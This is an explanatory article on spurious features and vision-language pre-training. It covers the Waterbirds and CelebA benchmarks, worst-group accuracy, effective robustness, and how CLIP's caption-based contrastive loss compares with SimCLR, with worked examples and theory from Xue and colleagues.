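# Learning from captions: how vision-language pre-training affects robustness to spurious features

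## Spurious features, and how robustness to them is measured

Vision-language pre-training trains image-recognition models on pictures paired with text, usually web photographs and their captions. The best-known such model is CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which OpenAI released in 2021 after training it on about 400 million pairs. Most earlier models learned from images that people had sorted into a fixed list of classes. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) examine why CLIP loses much less accuracy than those models when the test images change in character. One proposed explanation is that captions lead a model to rely less on features that merely accompany the right answer, such as the background behind a bird.

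The standard example is telling waterbirds from landbirds. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) trained ResNet-50, a common image network, on pictures in which 95% of the waterbirds had water behind them and 95% of the landbirds had land. Its accuracy was 97.3% on new pictures with the same mix, but 60.0% on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background, because it had partly learned to recognise water.

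The bird's shape is a core feature, a property of the image that determines the right label. The water is a spurious feature, which goes with the label in the training data but does not determine it. *The Clever Hans Mirage*, a survey (Jiang, Xie and colleagues, 2024; journal version Ye, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), denotes a group as g = (y, a), where y is the label and a is the spurious attribute. Two kinds of bird and two backgrounds make four groups. The background points to the wrong label in two of them, waterbirds on land and landbirds on water. These are the conflict groups, which the survey calls "bias-conflicting".

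Two kinds of change between training and test data matter here. In a group shift, the groups stay the same and only their frequencies change, as when a classifier trained mostly on images of ducks in ponds is tested on many images of ducks on lawns. In a natural shift, the test images were produced differently from the training images. They might be sketches instead of photographs, for example, or show objects from unusual viewpoints. Distortions computed from existing images, such as added noise or blur, do not count as natural shifts.

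The literature uses many other terms. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, list shortcut learning, simplicity bias and the Clever Hans effect among the names for essentially one problem, and complain that each research community mostly cites its own work. Clever Hans was a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its trainer's posture.

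### Why ordinary training lands on the background

Ordinary training adjusts a network f so as to lower its average loss over the training set. In the survey's notation this is

L_avg(f) = E_g E_(x,y)|g [ ℓ(f(x), y) ],

where ℓ is the penalty for a wrong or unsure prediction on image x, and each group g counts in proportion to how often it occurs. The spurious attribute appears nowhere in the formula. With the 95/5 split, a rule that looks at the background and ignores the bird already gets 95% of the training labels right, so learning the bird's shape can add little. Shape is also harder to fit than a large patch of blue. Simplicity bias is the name for this tendency of neural networks to pick up the simplest predictive pattern first, sometimes to the exclusion of better ones.

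Jiang and colleagues put the early phase of training schematically. Suppose an image splits into a core part x_c and a spurious part a. Let φ be the network's embedding (the vector into which it turns an image) and w_y the classifier's weights for class y. Then early on, often,

⟨φ(x), w_y⟩ ≈ ⟨φ(a), w_y⟩ ≫ ⟨φ(x_c), w_y⟩.

Nearly all of the score for "waterbird" comes from the water. They add that traces of the spurious feature stay in the embedding even after the network has learned the core feature. So an embedding can hold both features, and the classifier on top may use either.

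The results of Sagawa and colleagues fit this picture reasonably well. After one pass through the training data, their network had an average accuracy of 93.8% and a worst-group accuracy of 6.7%, close to the 95% and 0% that a pure background rule would score. After 300 passes, it reached the 97.3% and 60.0% given above. The background is probably not the only reason the worst-group accuracy started so low, because waterbirds are also the rarer class, and a partly trained network tends to predict the more common one.

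By the end of training, the network classified every training image correctly, including those in the conflict groups, but it still misclassified many new images from those groups. A network can memorise the conflict examples because there are so few of them. Once it has, the training loss is close to zero, and training no longer pushes the network to learn the shape of the bird properly.

### How Waterbirds and CelebA are built

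The bird pictures are composites. Sagawa and colleagues took bird photographs from Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011, which includes a pixel-level outline of each bird. They labelled seabirds and waterfowl (such as albatrosses, gulls, pelicans and mallards) as waterbirds and all other species as landbirds. Then they cut out each bird and pasted it onto a scene from another image collection, Places. The water scenes are oceans and natural lakes, and the land scenes are bamboo forests and broadleaf forests. The resulting dataset, Waterbirds, has 4,795 training images, and the smallest group, waterbirds on land, has 56.

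For the validation and test sets, they put half of each kind of bird on water and half on land, because keeping the training proportions would have left too few conflict images to measure accuracy on them. To get an average that corresponds to the training mix, they measured accuracy on each group separately and weighted the results by the group's share of the training set. A plain average over the balanced test images will be lower for the same classifier.

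CelebA, the other standard test, uses an existing collection of celebrity portraits instead of pasted images. The task is to tell blond hair from dark hair, where "dark" covers any face not labeled blond, and the spurious attribute is gender. The smallest group, blond men, makes up 1,387 of the 162,770 training images, or 0.9%. The same type of network scored 94.8% on average and 41.1% on its worst group.

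The same kind of network can use the core feature when the training objective rewards it, so the low scores are not caused by the images being too hard. Sagawa and colleagues also trained networks with group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which lowers the loss of whichever group is currently doing worst instead of the average loss. This method requires a group label for every training image. With strong regularisation, which limits how closely the network may fit its training data, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy to 91.4% on Waterbirds and 88.9% on CelebA. Ordinary training, tuned over the same range of penalties and stopping points, gave 63.7% and 47.8%.

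### Worst-group accuracy

The table works through a hypothetical classifier with results similar to the real one's. Sagawa and colleagues report the total number of examples and the size of the smallest group. The other group sizes follow from the 95/5 split, and the accuracies are invented.

| Group | Training images | Share | Made-up classifier | Background rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | about 3,490 | 72.8% | 99% | 100% |
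| Landbird on water | about 180 | 3.8% | 80% | 0% |
| Waterbird on water | about 1,060 | 22.2% | 96% | 100% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 1.2% | 60% | 0% |

The average, weighted by each group's share, is 0.728 × 99 + 0.038 × 80 + 0.222 × 96 + 0.012 × 60, or about 97.1%. Waterbirds on land contribute 0.7 points, so the average would still be above 96% if the classifier got every one of them wrong.

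Worst-group accuracy is the lowest figure in the column, here 60%:

Acc_wg(f) = min over g of (accuracy of f on group g).

The survey also lists two milder measures. Average-group accuracy weights every group equally, which gives (99 + 80 + 96 + 60) / 4 = 83.75%. Accuracy on the conflict groups alone is (80 + 60) / 2 = 70%. The background rule scores 95% on the weighted average, 50% on average-group accuracy, and 0% on both conflict-group and worst-group accuracy.

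Worst-group accuracy uses the minimum because it is the lowest accuracy a model can have under any shift in the proportions of the defined groups. Under such a shift, accuracy on the new test set is a weighted mean of the group accuracies, and only the weights change. A weighted mean can't fall below the smallest value being averaged, and it equals that value when the test set consists entirely of the worst group.

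Worst-group accuracy is noisy. Sagawa and colleagues report a worst-group accuracy of 47.8% for the ordinary CelebA network, with a standard deviation of 3.7 points, which corresponds to a test group of only about 180 faces. A difference of three or four points between two models on CelebA may therefore be due to chance. Delzer and Bender found a related problem in model selection. If the validation set is as skewed as the training set, it contains too few conflict images for their results to be a reliable basis for choosing settings. Waterbirds avoids this problem because its validation set is balanced, but real datasets seldom have one like it.

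### Natural shifts and effective robustness

The second family of tests starts from ImageNet, a collection whose standard version has about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. Researchers take a model that can recognise ImageNet classes and test it on images of the same classes from elsewhere. Fang and colleagues use five such test sets:

- ImageNetV2 repeats the collection of the original test images, with slight differences in how crowd workers selected them.
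- ImageNet-R contains renditions of 200 ImageNet classes, such as paintings and sculptures.
- ImageNet-Sketch contains black-and-white sketches of ImageNet classes.
- ObjectNet shows real objects, 113 of whose classes overlap with ImageNet, against random backgrounds and from random angles.
- ImageNet-A consists of unaltered photographs that a ResNet-50 got wrong.

Jiang and colleagues label ImageNet-R as synthetic in their table of datasets, while Fang and colleagues count it as natural. "Natural" seems the better fit, since people made its paintings rather than producing them by applying a filter to photographs.

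Most ImageNet models lose about 12 points of accuracy on ImageNetV2. People do about equally well on both sets, so the new images are not just harder. But a plain comparison of scores on the new set would be misleading, because models with higher ordinary accuracy nearly always score higher there too. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, proposed effective robustness to separate the two:

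ρ(f) = acc_shifted(f) − β(acc_ordinary(f)).

Here β(x) is a normal model's expected accuracy on the shifted test set, given ordinary accuracy x. If the shifted set covers only some of the ImageNet classes, x is the ordinary accuracy on those classes alone.

To find β, they took 78 models trained on standard ImageNet without any special measure for robustness, from AlexNet (2012) to the EfficientNets (2019). They plotted each model as a point, with ordinary accuracy on one axis and shifted accuracy on the other. They then rescaled both axes with the logit, log(p / (1 − p)), which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, and fitted a straight line through the points. Converting this line back to percentages gives β. The fit is almost perfect for ImageNetV2 (r² = 1.00) and slightly looser for ObjectNet (r² = 0.95).

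Taori and colleagues motivate the measure with a pair of models that will do for an example. Model A has 80% ordinary accuracy and 75% shifted accuracy. Model B has 90% and 76%. Suppose, to keep the arithmetic easy, that the fitted line has slope 1 and that the shift halves the odds of a right answer. An accuracy of 80% is odds of 4 to 1; halved, that is 2 to 1, so β(0.80) = 66.7%. An accuracy of 90% is odds of 9 to 1, which become 4.5 to 1, so β(0.90) = 81.8%. Then

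ρ(A) = 75 − 66.7 = +8.3 points,
ρ(B) = 76 − 81.8 = −5.8 points.

Model B is slightly better on the shifted images and yet less robust than its ordinary accuracy would lead one to expect.

Real values on ImageNetV2 were much smaller than this before caption-trained models. Among accurate models, the highest value Taori and colleagues highlight was 2.1 points, for a network trained on 11,000 classes. Another network, trained on 300 million images, had −0.23 points. When Taori and colleagues trained models on random fractions of ImageNet, down to one thirty-second, accuracy fell but the models stayed on the line, as they should if the measure is to separate robustness from accuracy.

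A model can have a high ρ and still have low accuracy under the shift, so the raw shifted accuracy needs checking too. On a test with neighbouring video frames, networks trained to withstand adversarial examples (images with tiny changes designed to cause errors) had an average ρ of 6.7 points, but the ResNet-50s among them scored on average 8.5 points lower under that shift than the plain network did. The baseline is also only a pattern in past models, and on ImageNet-A that pattern is not a single straight line. The images were selected using a ResNet-50, so weaker models score near chance, while above that level each extra point on ImageNet brings at least eight on ImageNet-A. Taori and colleagues therefore had to fit the baseline there in two pieces.

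### Why the two kinds of test can disagree

Waterbirds isolates one known spurious feature, the background, which its makers control. If a classifier does well on landbirds on land and badly on landbirds on water, the background is the obvious cause. The test is narrow, with only two classes, four kinds of scenery, and birds cut out and pasted onto backgrounds. It cannot detect reliance on a feature for which nobody has defined groups.

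A natural shift changes many things at once, and nobody has a full list of them. ObjectNet varies background, rotation and viewpoint together. A sketch loses the photograph's background, colour and texture, and some of the lost colour and texture may be core features for the class. In that case, a drop in accuracy on sketches is partly a failure to recognise the object at all. Effective robustness can also differ between natural shifts. A training recipe that combines two kinds of artificial image distortion, DeepAugment and AugMix, reached an effective robustness of 11.2 points on ImageNet-R, but the two networks with that recipe in Taori and colleagues' ImageNetV2 table have values of 0.25 and −0.08.

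A model could pass one kind of test and fail the other. For example, a classifier that used only feather texture would ignore the background and do well on every Waterbirds group, but it would fail on line drawings. It was hard to tell from the early work how often this happens with real models, because the two lines of research hardly overlapped. Taori and colleagues tested 204 models but included none trained with group DRO, because they knew of none for ImageNet.

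The scores also differ in whether they adjust for general ability. Effective robustness subtracts the score predicted from a model's ordinary accuracy, but worst-group accuracy has no such adjustment. A model that cannot tell a duck from a pheasant on any background will therefore have low worst-group accuracy for reasons unrelated to spurious features. Using the gap between average and worst-group accuracy partly corrects for this.

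This matters for CLIP, which *Calibrating Multi-modal Representations* (You, Min and colleagues, 2024) evaluates using the same four Waterbirds groups and worst-group accuracy. As a zero-shot classifier, CLIP compares an image with written descriptions of the classes. It needs no labelled images, so it was not trained on the 95/5 split. If it does badly on waterbirds on land, either it learned the link between waterbirds and water from its web captions and images, or it is not very good at recognising those birds.

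## Contrastive training with captions and with images alone

CLIP is trained without class labels. Each training step takes a batch of images with their captions and adjusts the network so that each image's embedding is closer to its own caption's embedding than to those of the other captions. Image-only contrastive training, of which SimCLR is the standard example, replaces the caption with a second altered crop of the same image. The two losses have almost the same formula, so the main argument for captions is that a photograph has much less in common with its caption than two crops of it have with each other.

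### One training step of CLIP

Each training step starts with N image-caption pairs. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021), which introduced CLIP, used N = 32,768. An image encoder turns each image into a vector, and a text encoder does the same for each caption. A linear projection maps both kinds of vector into a shared space, where they are scaled to length 1, giving u_i for image i and v_j for caption j. Their similarity is the cosine of the angle between them, s_ij = u_i · v_j, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

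The similarities fill an N by N table with the true pairs on the diagonal. Each row poses a multiple-choice question, namely which of the N captions belongs to this image. Each column asks which of the N images belongs to this caption. The loss averages the penalties over all rows and columns:

L = −(1/2N) Σ_i [ log( exp(s_ii/τ) / Σ_j exp(s_ij/τ) ) + log( exp(s_ii/τ) / Σ_j exp(s_ji/τ) ) ].

The fraction in the first logarithm is the probability the model assigns to the right caption for image i, and the fraction in the second is the probability it assigns to the right image for caption i. The loss is called symmetric because it applies cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, in both directions.

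The temperature τ sets how strongly differences in similarity affect the probabilities assigned to captions. CLIP's training starts at τ = 0.07, where a right caption with a similarity 0.1 higher than a wrong one's is about four times as probable. At τ = 0.01, the same difference makes it 22,000 times as probable. Training adjusts τ along with the network's weights, but Radford and colleagues did not let it fall below 0.01 because lower values made training unstable.

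"Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision" describes a first attempt in which the network predicted the words of the caption. This network learned to recognise ImageNet classes three times more slowly than a simpler version that predicted the words without their order. Training the simpler version to match images with captions instead made it a further four times more efficient.

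Several earlier methods also learned from captions. *VirTex* (Desai and Johnson, 2020) trained an image network from scratch on the captions of COCO, a collection of about 120,000 photographs described by crowd workers. *Learning Visual Representations with Caption Annotations* (2020) introduced ICMLM, which trains a network to fill in masked words of a caption using the image. CLIP is a simplified form of ConVIRT, which *Contrastive Learning of Medical Visual Representations from Paired Images and Text* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) introduced to match X-rays with sentences from their medical reports. *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training* (Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues, 2023) introduced a later variant, which classifies every combination of image and caption separately as a match or not, instead of dividing one total probability among the captions in a batch.

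### SimCLR in the same notation

SimCLR comes from Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*. It takes N photographs and makes two random crops of each, then resizes them, distorts their colours and blurs them, again at random. Let u_i and v_i now be the embeddings of the two crops of photograph i. The penalty for the first crop is

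ℓ(u_i) = −log [ exp(u_i·v_i/τ) / ( Σ_j exp(u_i·v_j/τ) + Σ_(j≠i) exp(u_i·u_j/τ) ) ],

and the loss is the average of such penalties over all 2N crops. The second sum is there because both crops of every other photograph count as mismatches. Each crop therefore has 2(N − 1) mismatches, where an image in CLIP has N − 1.

*Is a Caption Worth a Thousand Images?* (Santurkar, Dubois and colleagues, 2022) lists the other differences. SimCLR uses one encoder for both crops, while CLIP needs a separate one for text. SimCLR draws new crops each time a photograph is used in training, while CLIP reuses the same caption. CLIP also alters its images far less, applying only a random square crop.

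### A batch with two cows and a dog

The following batch has three pairs with made-up numbers. The example of cows on grass comes from *Understanding the Robustness of Multi-modal Contrastive Learning to Distribution Shift* (Xue, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023).

- A brown cow on grass in evening light, with the caption "a brown cow lying down".
- A spotted cow on grass under a grey sky, with the caption "a spotted cow chewing".
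- A black dog on sand at noon, with the caption "a black dog running".

Suppose the image and text encoders both represent the kind of animal and the colour of its coat, with equal weight. Two cows of different colours share one of these two features, so the similarity between one cow's image and the other cow's caption is 0.5.

| | "a brown cow lying down" | "a spotted cow chewing" | "a black dog running" |
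|---|---|---|---|
| Image of the brown cow | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Image of the spotted cow | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Image of the dog | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Let τ be 0.1. In the first row, the right caption gets exp(10) = 22,026, the other cow's caption exp(5) = 148, and the dog's caption exp(0) = 1. The right caption's probability is 22,026 / 22,175, or 99.3%, and the penalty is −log(0.993) = 0.007. The spotted cow's row has the same penalty, and the dog's row has a penalty close to zero. The columns have the same penalties as the rows, so the loss, which is the average penalty, is about 0.005.

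If the image encoder registers only grass or sand, the text encoder can still place both cow captions where the grass images lie. Each cow's image then fits both cow captions equally well, so its loss is log 2 = 0.69. The dog's loss is zero, which makes the average 0.46. The table gives the same calculation for several encoders, and for SimCLR on the same three photographs. The SimCLR calculation assumes that both crops show the animal and keep the original colours.

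| What the image encoder registers | Loss with captions | Loss with two crops |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (all embeddings identical) | 1.10 | 1.61 |
| Grass or sand | 0.46 | 0.73 |
| Cow or dog | 0.46 | 0.73 |
| Kind of animal and coat | 0.005 | 0.009 |
| Ground and light | 0.46 at best | 0.009 |

The methods differ in the last row. One cow photograph has evening light and the other a grey sky, and both crops of a photograph have the same light. SimCLR can therefore reach as low a loss by encoding ground and light as by encoding animal and coat. The captions do not mention the light, so knowing it does not help to decide which cow is lying down. The "at best" refers to an average over many such batches, because a network could memorise the light in individual photographs. Radford and colleagues did not consider overfitting a major concern with 400 million pairs.

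### What a caption leaves out

The argument for captions generalises from that last row. Two crops of one photograph share its background, colours and camera artefacts, and a model can achieve a low image-only loss by matching these alone. These features may even be more dependable than the animal, since a random crop can miss the cow but will rarely miss the lighting. A caption shares with its image only what somebody chose to write down, and people describing a photograph of a cow tend to write about the cow.

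Bleeker, Hendriksen and colleagues (2024), in *Demonstrating and Reducing Shortcuts in Vision-Language Representation Learning*, describe this using mutual information, I(a; b), which measures how much information a gives about b. An image embedding z is sufficient for a caption if I(z; caption) = I(image; caption), meaning that z keeps all the information the image contains about the caption. It is minimally sufficient if, among all sufficient embeddings, it keeps the least information about the image. Contrastive training is thought to produce roughly minimally sufficient embeddings, which would drop whatever the image does not share with the caption.

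However, a caption can share information about the grass with its image without naming it, because grass predicts the word "cow". In the worked batch, registering grass or sand therefore cut the caption loss from 1.10 to 0.46, exactly as much as registering cow or dog. Grass does not distinguish the two cows, so the rest of the loss goes away only if the encoder registers something that differs between them and that the captions mention, in this case the coat. Xue and colleagues argue, for a linear model, that such contrasts within a class favour the core feature.

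Even so, an encoder can fit the three pairs without learning what a cow looks like. One that detected grass and coat colour would also reach a loss of 0.005 by using grass as the cue for "cow". Its loss would rise only with a further example, such as a cow on sand.

Captions can also give too much or too little detail. If they read "a brown cow on the grass", the model benefits from encoding the grass in its own right. If both captions read just "a cow", no encoder can get the loss below 0.46, and the model is penalised for matching an image of a cow with an accurate description of it. Zhai and colleagues call the assumption that unpaired images and texts are unrelated "usually noisy and imperfect".

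Image-only training can destroy the shortcuts in the table by altering the images. Chen, Kornblith and colleagues noticed that histograms of pixel brightness could distinguish crops of one photograph from crops of another, so they added the colour distortion. When they raised its strength from one-eighth to full, the accuracy of a linear probe on ImageNet rose from 59.6% to 63.2%. With the same distortions, a supervised network's accuracy fell from 77.0% to 75.7%. Santurkar and colleagues cut the alterations for both CLIP and SimCLR back to resizing and cropping. Average accuracy on other datasets fell by 10% for CLIP and by 50% for SimCLR, so image-only training depends far more on its alterations than training with captions does.

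But colour distortion does not replace one background with another, such as grass with sand. Someone has to identify each shortcut in advance and find an alteration that removes it without harming the object, and no simple alteration does this for backgrounds.

For camera traces, the argument seems to be wrong about real models. Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025), in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, tested 47 encoders and found that CLIP-type models keep more of these traces than image-only models do. A linear classifier using the CLIP-type models' embeddings could predict with more than 80% accuracy how strongly an ImageNet picture had been compressed, sharpened or resized. For a large CLIP model, 70.0% of a photograph's ten nearest neighbours came from the same type of camera (smartphone or not), compared with 58.3% for the image-only model MoCo v3 and 54.1% for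 DINOv2. Some of that may reflect subject matter, since people photograph different things with their phones. But the CLIP-type models generally still showed stronger camera traces, by smaller margins, when Ramos and colleagues masked 95% of each image. Their experiments suggest that CLIP keeps these traces because its training doesn't alter images strongly. Matching images to captions doesn't require the encoder to keep camera traces, but nothing in the training removes them.

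### Shortcut learning in image-only training

The main evidence that image-only contrastive training neglects harder features when easier ones suffice dates from 2020 and 2021 and concerns SimCLR and closely related methods. In *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses*, Chen, Luo and Li (2020) built images with two competing features and varied how easy one of them was. In one set, each image contained two handwritten digits, the first always 20 by 20 pixels and the second ranging from that size to 80 by 80. When the digits were the same size, a linear probe on SimCLR's embedding recognised the first digit 98.7% of the time. When the second digit was at its largest, accuracy on the first fell to 20.3%, slightly above the 16.5% from an untrained network. Lowering the temperature raised this to 39.9%, while a supervised network stayed at 99%.

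In another test, they gave each image extra channels encoding a random number, the same for both crops. A few bits were enough to stop SimCLR from learning anything useful about the picture itself. An n-bit number can distinguish up to 2^n images, so each added bit doubles the batch size needed before the loss depends on anything else.

In the Waterbirds problem, ordinary supervised training learns to use the background because the background predicts the label. The random number suppressed the picture's features even though it predicts no label, simply because both crops had it and it was easy to read. This causes harm later if a classifier is built on an embedding that has little information about the bird's shape, because the classifier has to use whatever else is there.

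Robinson, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?*, proved that better optimisation does not solve this. With very many mismatches, the loss is lowest when the two crops of a photograph have the same embedding and the embeddings overall are spread evenly over the unit sphere. An encoder can achieve that spread using some features and ignoring the rest. The paper shows that if the features are independent and each is spread evenly over its own sphere, then for any one feature, an encoder that keeps it and an encoder that discards it can both reach the minimum loss.

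They also trained 33 encoders on artificial images that varied in colour, shape and texture. The encoders with lower loss tended to represent colour better but shape and texture worse. Making the mismatches harder, by lowering the temperature or choosing more similar images, improved how the encoders represented shape and texture but worsened how they represented colour.

The proof concerns a loss of the same family as CLIP's, and training with captions does not prevent feature suppression. Bleeker and colleagues added a meaningless identifier to each image and the same identifier to its captions. A CLIP model they fine-tuned and a smaller model they trained from scratch both learned mainly to match the identifiers. *Learning the Unlearned* (2024) accordingly treats feature suppression as a problem in both image-only and image-text training. Captions change which easy features the two sides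 of a training pair share, so their benefit depends on whether web captions share fewer harmful features with their images than two crops of an image share with each other.

Later image-only methods differ from SimCLR in their loss. DINO, for example, uses no mismatched images. It trains a network to reproduce the output of a slowly updated copy of itself on another crop of the same photograph, so training still favors features common to both crops. Chen, Luo and Li expected other methods without mismatched images to suffer from suppression too, and a preliminary test of one such method, BYOL, on the random-number images supported this.

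Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) provide more direct evidence on DINO in *Data or Language Supervision*. They trained CLIP and DINO on the same 10 million images, then looked for pairs of images that had similar representations in one model but not in the other. Pairs that were close only in CLIP tended to show the same type of object or contain the same text, while pairs that were close only in DINO tended to have similar colours or the same visual style. The argument for captions predicts this pattern, though linear probes on the two models did about equally well on ImageNetV2. The pattern also does not contradict the camera results, since DINO's strong alterations may well remove faint processing traces while leaving the overall colour scheme recognisable in both crops.

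### From class names to a classifier

To make a zero-shot classifier from CLIP, one writes a description of each class c, such as "a photo of a dog", and runs it through the text encoder, which gives a vector w_c of length 1. For an image with embedding u, the probability of class c is

P(c | image) = exp(u·w_c/τ) / Σ_k exp(u·w_k/τ),

and the predicted class is the one with the highest probability. This is the row calculation from training, with class descriptions in place of captions. It is also an ordinary linear classifier whose weights the text encoder has written, where a linear probe would fit them to labelled images.

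The wording of the descriptions affects accuracy. A class name alone can be ambiguous, since "crane" in ImageNet is both a bird and a machine, and captions on the web are rarely a single word. Radford and colleagues gained 1.3 percentage points on ImageNet by writing "a photo of a" before each name, and another 3.5 by averaging the embeddings of 80 different phrasings. Their best model reached 76.2%, about the same as the original ResNet-50, which was trained on ImageNet's labelled images.

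On Waterbirds, the classifier uses two descriptions, one for each kind of bird, and predicts "waterbird" when u·(w_water − w_land) is positive, where u is the image embedding and w_water and w_land are the text vectors for the two descriptions. A lake behind the bird therefore affects the prediction only if the image embedding encodes the lake and w_water − w_land has a component along the direction that encodes it.

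SimCLR and DINO have no text encoder, so they cannot produce a classifier from text and need a linear probe trained on labelled images. If those images come from the Waterbirds training set, the probe learns from the 95/5 split, whereas zero-shot CLIP does not. Comparing zero-shot CLIP with a linear probe on SimCLR therefore changes both the embedding and the classifier, and either could cause a difference in worst-group accuracy.

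## How much depends on what the captions say

If every caption is just the name of the class, training with captions uses the same information as training with labels. With such captions, an encoder that detects only grass or sand would reach the lowest possible loss on the earlier batch of two cows and a dog. Most of any advantage over labels must therefore come from what captions contain besides the class. For a linear model, Xue and colleagues worked out which extra details help and how many are needed.

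### Describing how the core feature varies

Xue and colleagues use two models of the training data. The simpler one has two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, which could be cows and camels. Each image has a background a, which is +1 for grass and −1 for sand. The image's core feature z_core equals y plus random variation with standard deviation σ_core, and its spurious feature z_spu equals a plus random variation with standard deviation σ_spu. In the training data, a equals y with probability p close to 1, but in the test data a is independent of y.

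The caption always gives the class and the kind of background. With probability π_core it also describes this particular animal ("a brown cow lying down"), and with probability π_spu it describes this particular background ("short, dry grass"). Training weights each image feature by its covariance with the features in the captions. Since a class description mentions the animal and no background, the zero-shot classifier predicts +1 when

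(1 + π_core σ_core²) z_core + (2p − 1) z_spu > 0.

Captions that describe the animal in more detail raise the weight on the core feature. Detail about the background does not appear in the formula, because it only strengthens the match between backgrounds in images and in texts. It would enter the formula if the text vector for a class had a background component, as the vector for "waterbird" may well have.

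Theorem 5.2 gives the resulting accuracy on the conflict groups, up to a term that vanishes as the training set grows:

Acc = Φ( (2 − 2p + π_core σ_core²) / √[ (1 + π_core σ_core²)² σ_core² + (2p − 1)² σ_spu² ] ),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. If p is almost 1, σ_core is 1 and σ_spu is almost 0, this simplifies to Φ(π_core / (1 + π_core)). The table adds the accuracy on images whose background fits the class.

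| Share of captions that describe the animal | Conflict groups | Background fits |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50.0% | 97.7% |
| 25% | 57.9% | 96.4% |
| 50% | 63.1% | 95.2% |
| 100% | 69.1% | 93.3% |

A supervised model in the same setting gets at most 33% accuracy on the conflict groups. A model trained on captions with no detail about the animal does better, so a different loss can change the result even when the information is the same. But even with complete captions, accuracy stays well below the 84% of a classifier that ignores the background. Richer captions outweigh the background but don't reduce its weight, which stays at 2p − 1.

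### Naming what else is in the picture

A caption can also help a model learn about classes other than the one the image is labelled with. Most photographs labelled "tree" show green leaves, so a supervised model may learn that being green is part of being a tree. Bare trees appear in the background of photographs labelled "wolf" and "ski resort", but those labels teach a supervised model little about trees. If the captions mention the bare trees, a model trained on the captions gets examples of trees that are not green.

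To formalise this, Xue and colleagues use 2m classes in m pairs. Each pair has its own core feature, which is +1 for one class and −1 for the other. It also has its own spurious feature of strength α, whose sign agrees with the core feature in training and is random in the test data. Both features also occur in images of the other classes, where they are β times as strong (β < 1) and have random signs. A caption always mentions the core feature of its own class and mentions each of the other features with probability π.

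Take a test image whose spurious feature has the wrong sign. Leaving out a common factor, its score for the right class is

1 + π(m − 1)β² − α².

The most dangerous wrong class is one whose two features both happen to have the right sign in this image. Its score is

β(1 + π(m − 1)β²) + βα².

The right class wins if the first expression is larger than the second, which is the case when π exceeds

π̃ = [ (1 + β)α² − 1 + β ] / [ (1 − β)β²(m − 1) ].

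This is the threshold in Theorem 5.4. Above it, accuracy on the test distribution is 100%, and below it, accuracy is at most 50%.

For a strong spurious feature, with α = 10 and β = 1/3, the numerator is 132.67 and the denominator is 0.0741(m − 1), so the threshold is about 1,791/(m − 1). Captions have to mention half of the features when m is about 3,583 (7,166 classes). With fewer than 1,792 pairs, the threshold is above 1, so even captions that mention every feature are not enough.

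The required share π falls as the number of classes m grows, but the number of features a caption has to mention stays about the same. Only the core features of other classes count towards the threshold, and a caption mentions π(m − 1) of them on average. At α = 10, each caption has to mention about 1,791 other things in the picture on average. The table shows how this number changes with α when β is 1/3.

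| Strength of the spurious feature (α) | Other core features a caption must name | Share needed with 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 1.8% |
| 2 | 63 | 12.6% |
| 3 | 153 | 30.7% |
| 10 | 1,791 | not reachable |

The threshold is just as sensitive to β. At α = 3, lowering β from 1/3 to 1/10 raises the required number of features from 153 to 1,000. Web captions are often a dozen words long, so the theorem predicts a benefit from them only if spurious features are about as strong as core features and other objects are fairly prominent.

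The numbers should not be taken literally, though. In this model, every image contains every feature, whereas most photographs contain no tree. The jump from 50% to 100% also comes from the idealised setting. Because the images have no noise and the training set includes every possible combination of features, all conflict images cross the threshold together. With real data, the change would probably be gradual.

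### Coloured digits and captions cut down to labels

Xue and colleagues tested Theorem 5.2 on the task of telling handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9. In training, 99.5% of the low digits had a background in one of three shades of blue, and 99.5% of the high digits had one in a shade of red. The test images had random colours. The captions were vectors of numbers, with one entry for the digit and another for the colour. Each entry held either the exact value (this digit, this shade) or the average of its category (any low digit, any blue), and the researchers varied how often it held the exact value.

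The caption-trained network was more accurate on the test images than a supervised one when the captions described the digit in enough detail. Its accuracy fell sharply when they gave less detail about the digit, but detail about the shade made almost no difference. The supervised network was the most accurate on images with the training colours, so better recognition in general does not explain the caption-trained network's advantage on the test images.

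The theorem predicts this pattern, but the experiment does not rule out another explanation. A caption that gives the exact digit is more specific than "low" or "high", the only labels used to train the supervised network. A supervised network trained to recognise all ten digits might also have relied less on colour.

For real photographs, Xue and colleagues used COCO and a subset of Conceptual Captions, a collection of about 3.3 million captioned web images. The subset had 296,801 images from 316 ImageNet classes. They trained one model with the original captions and another with each caption replaced by the class label, then tested both on six ImageNet test sets. Five are the natural shifts introduced earlier, and the sixth is the standard ImageNet test set, which counts as shifted here because the training images came from elsewhere. At similar ordinary accuracy, the model trained with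 class labels was less accurate on these sets than the one trained with the original captions.

To save computation, they froze the image and text encoders of a pretrained CLIP model and trained only a small three-layer network on top of each. Both versions therefore started from embeddings that full captions had already shaped. The result shows that labels are worse than captions for adapting such embeddings, but it is at most indirect evidence about training on labels from the start.

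### Captions and crops on the same images

Santurkar and colleagues instead trained whole models. They matched CLIP and SimCLR as closely as they could, using the same images, image network (a ResNet-50) and image augmentations, and tuned both extensively. They then froze each encoder and trained linear probes on 12 other datasets, including datasets of aircraft, cars, flowers, pets, textures and scenes.

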